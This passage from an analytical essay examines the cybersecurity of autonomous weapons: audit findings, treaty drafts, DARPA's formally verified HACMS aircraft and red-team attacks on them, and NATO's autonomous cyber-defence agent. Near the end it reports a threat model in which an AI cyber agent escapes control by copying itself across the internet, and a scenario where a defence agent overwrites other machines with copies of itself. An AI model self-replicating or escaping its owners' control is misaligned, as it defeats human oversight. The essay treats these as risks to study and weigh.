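By then the important choices may be too expensive to reverse. Suppose one processor in the example aircraft handles both radio messages and weapon release. A security team brought in after the design is finished can filter the radio messages but can't easily separate the two functions. A legal preference for commercial components makes this worse, because the military gets their flaws too.

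The study recommends that contracts include standards for cyber separability and state how the government will assess resilience. It acknowledges that neither the standards nor the assessment methods were mature enough to issue, so in 2022 a programme manager who wanted to follow the recommendation had no finished standard to put in a contract.

The problems continued once a weapon was in service. Air Force bases had set up mission defence teams to watch weapons for cyberattacks, and Snyder and Heitzenrater compare them with aircraft mechanics. A mechanic gets approved tools made for the job and a manual with exact steps from the office in charge of the aircraft. If the manual is wrong or doesn't cover the problem, the mechanic can formally report it and ask for help. The defence teams had largely worked out their own methods. Their most common tool was designed for ordinary networks and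 was of little use on many of the specialised computers inside a weapon. The teams also had to seek permission themselves to connect such tools, any of which might give an attacker another way in.

Policy did not generally require the teams to report incidents to the programme office in charge of the weapon. A team at one base could therefore find malware in an aircraft without telling the office responsible for every aircraft of that type. The paper recommends that the Air Force copy the system it already uses to maintain parts such as hydraulic pumps, with approved tools, written procedures and reports that reach the programme office.

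### What happened when testers attacked

For their 2018 review, auditors at GAO read reports of tests that the military had carried out on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials, including those in nine programme offices. Operational testers had routinely found vulnerabilities that could affect the weapons' missions. The testers' easy takeovers come from these military tests, as GAO did not attack any weapons itself.

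The faults closely match the principles. Poor passwords and unencrypted communications, which helped the testers get in, are failures to verify who is asking for access. Monitoring also failed in one test, where the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers but was on so constantly that the operators had stopped paying attention to it. In another test, the programme had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same ones again.

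Programme officials who met the auditors nonetheless believed their weapons were secure, and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. Chitikila's GAO presentation about the review, *DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity* (2019), lists problems including discounting results, pointing to controls and not understanding the threat. Three years later, Snyder and Heitzenrater criticised a practice similar to pointing to controls.

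The officials may have been right about particular tests, since testers sometimes have help that an enemy would lack. But the tests were also easier to withstand than real attacks in some ways, because they did not reflect the full range of threats, and some programmes had not been tested at all. GAO concluded that the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) quotes GAO's judgement that the Pentagon probably had a whole generation of systems whose designers had not adequately considered cybersecurity.

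The review can't be used to estimate what share of American weapons an enemy could take over, because GAO chose its nine programmes for variety, not as a representative sample. GAO also warned that programmes may repair a flaw found in development before the weapon enters service. Most of the tests reflected policies from before 2014, when the Pentagon began a more concerted effort to secure its weapons. The results are therefore strong evidence that major weapons got far into development with elementary faults, but much weaker evidence about weapons designed recently.

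Later evidence is less complete but consistent with this. In 2021, GAO reported that some weapon contracts omitted cybersecurity requirements or didn't specify how the government would check that the contractor had met them. Contractors have little reason to spend money on security that their contracts don't require. The Pentagon also disclosed risks in the B-2 bomber and other systems that year. The details are secret, but the disclosure suggests that weapons already in service also had serious problems.

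The US military accepted the principles in its policies, but as of 2022 it was following them unevenly. Most of the evidence comes from an American audit office and an American research organisation, so it reveals little about other armed forces. The lack of similar reports from other countries may reflect better security or only less disclosure.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires hardware and software to have safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity appropriate to the harm that an unintended engagement or an intruder could cause. By that standard, an aircraft with six munitions needs more protection than a boat carrying ammunition ashore.

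The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and further tests when the system changes. Retesting is sensible, but it makes it harder to follow the advice to install repairs quickly. If testing a repaired version takes two months, the military must either ground the fleet for that time or keep flying it with a flaw the enemy may know about.

The word "appropriate" leaves much to the judgment of the officials who review each weapon. The directive doesn't prescribe signed updates, verified start-up or separate backups. For cybersecurity, it relies on the Pentagon's general rules, which use the same Risk Management Framework that the RAND study found inadequate. In principle, a programme could meet the requirement largely with controls added after the design was finished.

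### Hacking in the UN talks

International talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In 2019 the states in these talks adopted eleven guiding principles. Under principle (f), states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, the risk that terrorists will obtain the weapons, and the risk of proliferation. The principles are not binding, and a state could satisfy this one without adding any protection against hacking.

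A group of government experts later drafted the elements of a possible agreement. The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), doesn't mention hacking or cybersecurity, but several of its provisions would limit what malware could do. Under these provisions, states should restrict how long a weapon operates, where it operates, what kinds of target it attacks and how many attacks it can make on its own. If the example aircraft could attack only twice per flight, a hijacker could use only two of its six munitions, unless the malware could reset the attack counter.

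Under the draft, people should also be able to deactivate weapons in time, or the weapons should be able to destroy or disable themselves. This would let an owner stop a hijacked weapon, but a radio-operated off-switch is another access point, and an enemy who gained control of it could switch off the whole fleet. Another provision is meant to prevent the system from making significant changes to its mission parameters without human intervention. Read literally, it covers changes the system makes on its own but not changes made by an intruder, since the intruder is also human.

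In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, supports the July 2026 draft's requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable, qualities that malware can destroy. It also asks states to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, but it does not ask for a clause on hacking.

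The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. When their chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to other diplomats, he said it covered the definition of these weapons, the law that applies to them, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He doesn't mention cybersecurity in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, but a summary this general could easily leave out a single clause.

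According to a United Nations transcript of the session on 4 September, the chair explained that a weapon falls within the final definition because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended it for. A drone that waits for approval only because of a software setting might therefore count as an autonomous weapon. That seems right if an attacker can use malware to change the setting.

In the same session, Türkiye stated that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations and should not be read as requiring states to share source code. Other governments are likely to be just as protective of their software. This makes any future cybersecurity rule hard to enforce, because a state that keeps its code secret can claim to have met almost any standard.

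At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the treaty's members agreed on a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. Neither account mentions a decision about hacking.

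A treaty may need to require states to protect their own weapons, because an army's wish to keep the enemy out doesn't ensure that it succeeds. The United States had both the motive and the money to secure its weapons, yet testers took control of them with fairly simple tools. The owner also doesn't bear all the harm when somebody hijacks a weapon, because the victims may be civilians or a neighbouring country with no say in the owner's security spending. States that want explicit wording on hacking have until 2028 to press for it, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block it.

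## Can software be built so that malware cannot reach the controls?

Isolation stops a compromised component from reaching others except through permitted channels, and formal verification can prove that the isolation holds. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from August 2012 to April 2017, is probably the most thorough public test of the two together. Engineers rebuilt the software of a hobby quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter almost ten metres long that can fly itself. A red team tried to break into both aircraft before and after the rebuild.

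HACMS was an experiment on research aircraft, so it provides evidence about what engineers can build but little about what armed forces have in service. The work on aircraft cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that supplied the operating systems. A second team did similar work on ground vehicles.

### How the red team took over the original aircraft

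Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who managed the programme for DARPA, set out the rules of the test in *The HACMS program*. They assumed an enemy who knows everything about the aircraft, including its source code, but has no physical access to it. They focused on remote attacks because one enemy can use them against many machines over a wide area at once. For each assessment, the red team had six weeks with the vehicles, the documents and the code. Its members also attended design meetings, according to Fisher's short summary, *DARPA's HACMS Program*.

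That is more help than most attackers get, and it makes the later results more convincing. Without it, the red team might have failed only because the design was secret, and a state can often learn a secret design.

The original machines did badly against the red team, which connected to the quadcopter in flight, instructed it to ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took over flying the aircraft. This did not surprise Fisher and colleagues, since hobby drone makers probably worry more about customers losing control of their aircraft than about attacks by strangers.

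Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack the helicopter, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. The red team got in within an hour, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. It exploited configuration and memory faults in components from outside suppliers, and from there reached the flight control computer. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018) write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

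### How the engineers rebuilt the software

Testing can't rule out a flaw of this kind. Suppose an aircraft accepts radio messages 100 bytes long. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256¹⁰⁰ possible messages, more than 10²⁴⁰, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. A proof can cover them all because it is about the program's instructions. If it shows that the program never copies more than 100 bytes into a space that holds 100, no message can overflow that space.

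Cofer and colleagues began with a model of the architecture, a precise description of every component, the connections between components and the data that each connection carries. They then used software tools to prove claims about the model. One claim was that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station. This requires that the encryption works and that every command passes through the decryption component before anything acts on it. A tool checked the second condition by following each route a message could take through the model. The check would fail if an engineer later added a direct connection from the radio to the motors.

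Another tool uses contracts, which state what each component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. The tool tries to prove that the whole system behaves correctly if every component meets its contract. The engineers used it on the rules for sharing the helicopter between ground stations, some of which may control its camera but not its flight. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) gives one of the guarantees, that the aircraft accepts navigation commands only from a station with level 4 control. When the tool can't find a proof, it produces an example of how the system could go wrong. It doesn't prove that individual components meet their contracts, so the engineers had to establish that in other ways, including ordinary testing.

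Next, the engineers wrote the components. Most aircraft software is in C or C++, languages that let a program write outside the memory assigned to it, which is how buffer overflows happen. The team created a more restrictive language called Ivory, which does not let programs calculate arbitrary memory addresses and fixes the length of every list in advance. They rewrote all of the quadcopter's flight control functions in Ivory, along with the helicopter's critical control and communication functions. Ivory prevents memory errors, but a program written in it can still do the wrong thing, such as fly the aircraft at the wrong height because a programmer confused feet with metres.

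The components then needed an operating system that would keep them apart. The kernel, the core of an operating system, decides which programs may use which memory and devices, so a flaw in it can defeat every barrier between programs. The mission computers on both aircraft used seL4, a very small kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. Under seL4, a program can use a resource only if it holds a "capability", a token that identifies the resource and what the program may do with it. An attacker who completely controls one program still can't read or change another program's memory unless the controlled program holds a capability for that memory.

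seL4's developers proved that its code does what its specification requires. They also proved that no component can gain more authority than the system's policy allows, or read or change another component's data without permission. For one type of processor, they extended the proof to the machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code) being correct.

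Last, the engineers turned the model into a system image, the complete package of software loaded onto a computer. A system of this size contains tens of thousands of capabilities and related objects, and one mistake among them could connect two components that the model keeps apart, so the engineers generated the settings and the connecting code directly from the model. They had not verified most of the tool that did this, but they had verified the code that components on seL4 use to exchange messages.

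### What a hijacked camera can still do

The camera is a good test of the design because the engineers trusted its software least. On the quadcopter, that software ran on Linux, an ordinary operating system with millions of lines of code and presumably some undiscovered flaws.

*Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017) describes an attack on a version of the quadcopter without the protection. The attackers got into the camera software through an open Wi-Fi link. A memory flaw then let them reach the encryption keys that the aircraft used to recognise its ground station. They replaced the keys with their own, and the quadcopter began accepting commands from their ground station instead of the real one.

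In the rebuilt version, Linux and the camera software run inside their own partition, a section of the computer that seL4 separates from the rest. An attacker who takes over this partition completely still can't read or replace the keys, because they are in the memory of a separate encryption component and the partition has no capability for that memory. The attacker also can't send an order directly to the flight control computer, because only the encryption component is connected to it.

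The partition has one channel out, which carries messages to the encryption component so that pictures can reach the ground. The attacker can send anything through this channel, including a forged flight command. But the encryption component forwards commands to the flight control computer only if they carry valid authentication, and the attacker doesn't have the key. The whole argument depends on that component working correctly, but it is far smaller than Linux, so engineers can examine it much more closely.

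The attacker can still destroy or fake the pictures. This is more serious on the helicopter, whose camera can lock onto a point on the ground, calculate its coordinates and have the aircraft circle it. Klein and colleagues say that the worst a hijacked camera can do is send false data to the mission software, which checks what it receives. A check can reject coordinates that are impossible or outside the permitted area, but it will probably accept coordinates that are wrong by 300 metres. The helicopter will then circle the wrong place even though its barriers are intact.

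### Attacks on the rebuilt aircraft

The engineers delivered the rebuilt quadcopter 16 months into the programme. The red team spent six weeks trying to disrupt it by radio and failed. A DARPA specialist called it probably "the most secure UAV on the planet", though it could then do only about 80 percent of the original's waypoint navigation.

The second assessment, 18 months later, covered both aircraft and was much harder to pass. The red team attacked from outside but also received administrator rights in the Linux partition, so it could run any software there. This simulated an attacker who had already hijacked the camera. After another six weeks, the red team had neither broken in remotely nor got out of the partition. In one test it attacked from inside the partition while the quadcopter was flying. The attack wrecked the camera software, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly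 kept working.

The helicopter faced two attacks in flight on 9 February 2017, near a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona. One was a supply-chain attack, in which malware already inside the camera software tried to change the waypoints and take the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The other began with a compromised USB device plugged in during maintenance, in the socket that normally holds the flight-data drive. On the original software, the virus spread from the data-recording program to the camera and made it fold away, so the crew had to abandon the mission. On the rebuilt software, the virus couldn't get past the data-recording program, and the malicious camera software couldn't affect the flight.

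DARPA emphasizes that this experiment risked the lives of two test pilots, but the risk was reduced because the helicopter carries a safety pilot who can switch off the autonomous functions and take over. Klein and colleagues report that the safety pilot didn't touch the controls during the flight. The attacks used malware prepared for the experiment, and the published accounts don't give their duration. The flight is therefore good evidence that the barriers work on a real aircraft in real time, but weaker evidence than the six-week assessments that a skilled attacker can't find a way around them.

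In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to attack it. Nobody succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, even though the hackers were free to do anything inside the camera's partition. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the people behind seL4, announced the result in *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers*. DARPA had disabled the drone's ability to fly, as safety rules required.

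The public accounts of the DEF CON trial mention only one day, 6 August, and don't say how many people tried or for how long. Anyone who knew of a flaw in seL4 would also have had good reasons not to reveal it at a convention, since it would be worth a lot of money to a government. I give the trial little weight compared with the earlier tests.

### Flaws that remained

When the programme ended, Cofer told reporters that his team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". DARPA still says that nobody has successfully hacked the system. But the red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), says that vulnerabilities remained at the end, though it credits the engineers with unprecedented security against many important classes of attack.

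Some of the flaws the red team found were in the specifications. A proof shows that software meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong. On one of the aircraft, the red team found a way around the geofence, which was meant to keep the vehicle inside a set area. On one of the ground vehicles, it found a way to make the vehicle crash into obstacles, because the engineers had modelled its braking badly.

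Invented numbers can illustrate the braking case. A vehicle moving at speed v that slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres. An engineer can prove that the vehicle always starts to brake at least 10 metres from an obstacle. If the real brakes achieve only 2.5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 20 metres and hits an obstacle 10 metres away. The proof is still correct, but an attacker who knows about the braking error can cause a crash without malware by getting the vehicle to move fast towards something solid.

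Draper Laboratory also found weaknesses in communications, because the programme had decided early on to leave out much of communications security. It found too that non-experts sometimes misused the tools and overestimated the guarantees they had. This problem could get worse as the method spreads, since most engineers in the defence industry are not experts in formal verification.

Draper Laboratory's findings don't contradict the main result. Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in any verified component it examined in the final phase. But DARPA's claim that nobody has hacked the system seems too strong unless "hacked" excludes getting an aircraft past its geofence.

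### What the proofs take for granted

HACMS's assumptions leave other gaps. The program assumed that the hardware was correct, so its results don't cover a processor that a hostile supplier has altered. It also left out attacks that need physical access to the aircraft. The maintenance USB attack in the final flights partly addressed this, but an enemy with a captured aircraft in a laboratory can do much more.

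The proofs about seL4 also had gaps. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a presentation by seL4's supporters, lists three. The developers had not yet verified the code that starts the kernel, had described some of the processor's memory hardware only in simplified form, and had not ruled out timing channels. A timing channel lets one program learn about another by measuring how long operations take. If the encryption component takes slightly longer with some keys than with others, a hijacked camera might be able to work out part of the key without reading the memory that holds it.

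Software that has been proved correct can still have bugs where the proof relies on assumptions. CompCert is a compiler whose developer proved that it translates programs correctly. Fisher and colleagues describe a 2011 study in which John Regehr, a computer scientist, tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. He found none in its verified middle section, where every other compiler he tested had bugs. This result is encouraging for the use of proofs, but it also suggests that attackers will concentrate on whatever the proofs leave out.

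The helicopter's flight control computer was one such place. Its hardware required VxWorks, a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. Cofer and colleagues called this "not optimal" but acceptable, since the mission computer with seL4 stood between the flight control computer and the outside world. This arrangement protects against malware that arrives by radio or through the camera, but it wouldn't stop malware that a supplier had built into the flight control software itself. The quadcopter was better protected in this respect, because its flight control computer ran a verified system called eChronos.

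### The attacker with valid authority

Cofer and colleagues assumed that every command from an authorised user is legitimate, even a command to crash, and no proof about the aircraft can remove that assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a military aircraft, whose commander may have good reasons to destroy it or to fly it somewhere that looks absurd to a programmer. But it means the aircraft can't distinguish a strange order from a hostile one. They write that "no straightforward mitigation is possible" if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity.

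An attacker with a stolen password could send the aircraft a harmful command that would pass every check on board. Malware in the ground station, of the kind reported at Quantum Systems, could have the same effect by altering a flight plan before the ground station encrypts it.

The proofs could even help the attacker here. The engineers proved that the quadcopter's motor controller will eventually act on any valid, authenticated message that reaches it. This is meant to stop malware on board from blocking the owner's orders. If an attacker sends such a message, the proof guarantees that the aircraft will act on it too.

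The geofence can reduce the harm, since it overrides other commands when the aircraft is about to leave its area. Fisher and colleagues report that in the final demonstration, malware could not get the helicopter out of its zone, whether it was loaded by a disloyal maintenance worker or was already in a camera. But if the ground station can move the boundary, so can malware in the ground station. A boundary that nobody can move during a mission avoids this problem, but may make the aircraft useless if the fighting moves elsewhere.

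The engineers could have applied the same method to the ground station. This would make the station harder to infect, but it would not stop a disloyal operator or someone with a stolen password. Stopping them requires a check outside the compromised account, perhaps a second person who judges whether the order makes sense or a fixed limit on what any single user can order.

The engineers also accepted that they could not prevent jamming, or stop an attacker from flooding the receiver with messages that the aircraft must examine before rejecting. No program can guarantee that the owner's commands will arrive. The engineers could only require the aircraft to reject unauthorised commands and to follow a set procedure when the link fails.

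### Proofs about code and choices about targets

HACMS protected the software that flies an aircraft and handles its messages. An autonomous weapon also has to choose what to attack, and the proofs don't cover that choice when a trained model makes it.

The hard part is writing the specification. An engineer can state precisely that no message may overflow its space in memory, or that only the encryption component may communicate with the flight control computer. To prove that the example aircraft attacks only enemy radar vehicles, she would need to state precisely which patterns of pixels show an enemy radar vehicle, in any weather, from any angle, under camouflage nets or half behind a barn. Nobody can write that down, which is why a model has to be trained. Fisher and colleagues say that even for a kernel it is hard to state formally what correct behaviour means.

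An engineer can still prove that the program running the model multiplies the weights correctly, that no picture can make it overflow its memory, and that nobody can change the weights without permission. These proofs would still hold if the model had a backdoor, and seL4 would protect the corrupted weights from interference just as it protects good ones.

The HACMS result closest to this problem is the braking error. The engineers had to describe one physical property of one vehicle, and they still got it wrong in a way an attacker could use. A specification of lawful targets would have to describe much more of the world.

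Verified isolation can still limit what a bad model does. It can stop a model that has chosen the wrong target from releasing a munition by itself, if a separate partition controls the release and first waits for a person's approval or checks the aircraft's position. The proof would then show that the weapon can't fire without approval, but not whether the approval was wise, which would depend on what the person knew.

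### What verification costs

The seL4 developers spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and nine improving their tools, according to Fisher and colleagues. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for each line of code.

At that rate, verifying all of an aircraft's software would take a lot of work. The helicopter's original mission computer ran 87,000 lines of the manufacturer's code, not counting Linux. If each line took as much effort as a line of seL4, the proof would be about 4.2 million lines long and take 96 person-years. The comparison is crude, because kernels are unusually hard to verify. CompCert took only three person-years for 42,000 lines of code and proof combined. Even so, Fisher and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would ever verify all software to this standard, and said that most software doesn't need it.

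Isolation makes the cost of verification manageable because it reduces the amount of code that has to be correct. If the camera software can't affect the flight, nobody needs to verify it for flight safety. Klein and colleagues describe how to convert an existing aircraft in stages. Engineers first run all the old software in a single partition on top of seL4. This adds no security, but it lets them split the software into several partitions with narrow channels between them. They then rewrite the most important parts and leave the rest as it was. Boeing's engineers did most of this work on the helicopter, which suggests that a defence contractor can learn the method, though the tools' inventors helped them.

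Verified software can be nearly as fast as unverified software. On a standard measure of how quickly a kernel passes messages, seL4 took 227 processor cycles, about 10 percent more than the 206 an unverified kernel took. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

Klein and colleagues claim that engineers can now build highly secure systems on the seL4 kernel for less than the cost of traditional testing. They developed seL4, so they have an interest in making this claim, and the saving presumably depends on someone else having already paid for the kernel's proof. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* argues strongly for the method but acknowledges that it needs scarce expertise, that training takes time and that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones. It says the initial investment should pay for itself later.

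Updates also add to the work, because a change in verified code can break its proof, and somebody then has to repair the proof before the guarantee applies again. Computers can recheck the parts of the proof that still hold, which saves a lot of effort. But any repair adds to the delay that retesting already causes.

### From experiment to armed forces

In the programme's last phase, researchers studied how to apply the method to other military equipment, including small ground robots, transport vehicles, ship controls, satellites and networked weapons. Each study produced a report, and some included a working demonstration on part of the system. In April 2017 DARPA gave the Rockwell Collins team another contract, initially to support US Navy programmes. Congress later used a defence authorisation act to tell the Pentagon to study the HACMS tools.

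DARPA says it has since applied the tools successfully to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and that many of the tools have passed to the armed services for further development and operational use. These claims are weaker evidence than the original experiment because DARPA doesn't name a weapon in service that relies on the tools or describe what a red team could do to the satellites or trucks. In 2023 DARPA chose HACMS as its most influential programme of ten years earlier, but that doesn't establish how many aircraft use the work.

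DARPA's later programmes deal with some of the obstacles. One, SafeDocs, worked on parsers, the programs that read incoming data and convert it into a form that other software can use. On an aircraft, they include the software that reads incoming radio messages. According to DARPA, roughly 80 percent of the software vulnerabilities in a widely used public catalogue are related to parsing. SafeDocs produced prototype tools for building verified parsers for common electronic documents, and DARPA wants to extend them to other formats. It has not said that any weapon's radio uses a verified parser built with these tools.

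Another programme, PROVERS, aims to help engineers without specialist training design software that is easy to verify, and to reduce the work of repairing proofs after a change. If it succeeds, it would address both the tool misuse that Draper Laboratory found and the delay in updating verified software. Armed forces would still have to require verification in their contracts, and in 2022 the US Air Force lacked a finished standard even for separate backups.

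## What happens when both the malware and the defence are autonomous?

Verified isolation can confine malware to one part of an aircraft, but something still has to find and deal with it. On an office network, security staff do this. An aircraft over enemy territory may be out of contact with such staff for hours, so military researchers have proposed giving it a defence agent that can act without waiting for a person. They also expect malware to become autonomous.

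### Why human defenders may be too late

Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, predict malware that makes its own plans, unlike the dormant code described earlier, which follows a plan its author fixed in advance. Once inside a system, this malware would find targets, work out a route to them, and devise the attack on the spot. If a defender blocked one route, the malware could look for another.

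They argue that people could not respond in time because there would be too many machines to watch, the attacks would move too fast, and few soldiers have the skills. An enemy might also jam the radio during a cyberattack, so that defenders couldn't tell whether the jamming or the cyberattack had caused a fault.

The defenders' distance from the machines is also a problem. Kott (2018) explains in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* that sensors on each machine normally send data to a central site, where powerful computers and human analysts look for malware and order repairs remotely. Jamming breaks this arrangement, as does radio silence, which a force may impose on itself to avoid being located.

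The point about lost contact is the strongest part of the case, and it doesn't depend on the malware being intelligent. Simple malware that becomes active over an enemy coast would also be out of the human defenders' reach. Théron and Kott predict self-planning malware but give no example of it. They also had an interest in the answer, since Kott chaired the NATO group designing the defence agent and Théron worked for the defence company Thales.

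Kott wrote in 2018 that the AI of the time could not cope with a real battlefield, where an agent would have to learn quickly from a few examples, some of them planted by the enemy. The agent would also have to run on a small processor with little electric power. AI has improved enormously since then, but a small aircraft can still carry only limited computing hardware.

### How NATO's defence agent is meant to work

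*Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes a NATO design for an agent that defends a vehicle on which at least one computer is, or may be, already infected. The agent doesn't try to keep malware out. Scientists from 11 countries worked on the design between 2016 and 2019.

The agent first collects data from the vehicle's computers, such as logs, network traffic and file changes. It also monitors itself. It then compares this data with stored patterns of healthy and unhealthy behaviour to identify the state of the system. In one of the group's examples, the vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed, and the agent has detected an unfamiliar kind of radio transmission.

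The agent then plans by listing the actions open to it, which in this example are to do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the whole computer system. It predicts the state each action would lead to, then the actions possible from there, building a tree of possible futures. In one branch, a weapon might malfunction even though the radio is off. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans, so the agent has to abandon most branches without exploring them.

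The agent then chooses a plan by weighing speed, effectiveness and risk against the goals of the mission. In combat, it takes one of the first plans it finds, which might be to restore the changed file from a backup. On a parked vehicle, it has more time and might create a fake password file to see whether anything opens it, which would reveal something about the attacker.

To carry out the plan, the agent has the powers of a system administrator. It can delete or quarantine software and change settings, and it then checks whether these actions worked. Kott and colleagues admit that the agent may break a friendly computer or delete important data. They argue that this risk must be weighed against the deaths the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

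The agent also learns from the results, though designers may want to restrict this. It could learn continuously, only record its experience for engineers to use later, or not learn at all during a mission. Learning in the field can go wrong. The group specifically warns that an agent whose requests to headquarters keep going unanswered because of jamming might learn to stop asking.

Finally, the agent hides, because malware that finds it will try to destroy it. One of the group's papers proposes running the agent outside the operating system it protects, so that malware in control of that system can't easily see it or feed it false information. The agent also splits its messages into small pieces and mixes them with normal traffic. This can cause problems for the owner, because another security program would flag messages hidden this way as suspicious.

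### Twenty-eight seconds with a defence agent

The NATO report includes a scenario in which agents defend several devices on a military network. The times in the scenario are invented, but the order of events shows how much an agent would have to decide alone.

Malware gets onto a device unnoticed at 0.1 seconds. The agent detects suspicious activity at 0.2 seconds and almost immediately asks headquarters for instructions. After three seconds without a reply, it asks two neighbouring agents. It stops waiting for them at ten seconds, and at twelve it blocks or redirects the malware's communications, moving the malware into a decoy environment where the agent can monitor it. The agent does this instead of deleting the malware because it may have identified it incorrectly.

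At 23 seconds, one of the neighbours replies, but the digital signature on its message is invalid. The agent concludes that an enemy may have compromised that neighbour. Within about five seconds, the agent quarantines the neighbour's software and overwrites it with a copy of itself.

The first half of the scenario is sensible, but an invalid signature is weak evidence for taking the last step. It shows only that something is wrong with the message. The neighbour may be infected, but jamming may also have garbled the reply, or an enemy may have forged it. If the reply was forged, the enemy would have tricked one healthy agent into attacking another. The result would be worse if the first agent were infected, because it could spread the infection by overwriting its neighbours.

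Kott and colleagues recognise the danger of uncontrolled copying, and mention the Morris worm, a program that copied itself out of control across the early internet. They suggest that an agent should need approval from several other machines before it copies itself, and should delete itself if it leaves its own network. This approval would be hard to get on a jammed battlefield, where the agent in the scenario couldn't get a timely answer from even two machines.

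### What engineers had built

Nobody had built the whole agent by the time the NATO group finished its work. The group's report describes two systems that cover parts of the design, and both work mainly by deception.

AHEAD puts decoys such as fake services inside an organisation's real computers. A central controller watches for anyone who touches them and changes the decoys in response. The other system, AMDS, studies a piece of malware to find out what it looks for, then builds a false environment to mislead it. Its prototype was a long way from defending an aircraft in combat. It ran in virtual machines on a single computer, recognised only malware already on file, and had one plan in its library, which was to plant fake passwords for a file-transfer program.

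The group proposed three phases of further work lasting eight or nine years in total. The first would end by comparing the agent's repair plans with those of experienced human defenders, and the last would require several agents to defeat an attack that none could handle alone. Théron and Kott did not expect armed forces to use the technology daily for at least 10 to 15 years, or until 2029 to 2034 at the earliest. They listed twelve unsolved problems, including how to certify such an agent and how it should decide whether to trust another one. They also thought that much machine learning prepared agents badly for a long contest because it trained them to respond to one move at a time. For example, an agent may win the first exchange by deleting a file but provoke a reply it hasn't planned for.

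### Could an AI run the whole attack?

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that states will build AI agents that plan and carry out entire cyber operations, and that such an agent could escape its owner's control. They focus on threats to power, water and fuel supplies rather than weapons, but autonomous malware aimed at weapons would use similar technology.

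Dubber and Lazar divide an attack into seven stages, from studying the target to the final harmful act, and argue that AI tools can already do the first six more or less independently. Their evidence varies a lot. Google has observed Chinese and Iranian hackers asking its Gemini model how to gain more control over a computer, then using the answers in real intrusions, but people were running those attacks. Some of the other examples are laboratory demonstrations. They acknowledge that there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed a fully autonomous agent, and that the seventh stage, in which the agent decides by itself how to achieve its aim, is the weakest.

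Dubber and Lazar conclude that the remaining work is mostly to join the parts together. This may be harder than it sounds, because errors accumulate. If an agent succeeds at each of seven stages 90 percent of the time, it completes all seven in one attempt only about 48 percent of the time. At 80 percent per stage, the figure falls to 21 percent. The agent can try again, but each failure gives the defender another chance to notice. However, Dubber and Lazar were describing the AI of 2025, and they point out that AI agents have been completing longer and longer tasks. Joining the stages requires that ability, so the gap has probably narrowed.

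The most alarming part of their argument is that an agent could escape by copying itself across the internet and dividing its model among many machines, so that defenders would have to find every piece. They accept that delays between distant machines would slow such an agent down, but call this an engineering problem. This escape scenario is the most speculative part of the paper, because it combines several techniques that researchers have mostly studied separately.

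Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that AI agents are too easily confused to work unsupervised. They say network traffic comes in standard, labelled formats, so an agent has much less to interpret than a robot looking at a street. They add that two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 although neither could adapt to its surroundings. The worms are good evidence that automated malware can be very destructive, but poor evidence that a planning agent would be reliable, because a program that only copies itself and wrecks what it finds has far fewer decisions to get wrong.

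### From an office network to an aircraft

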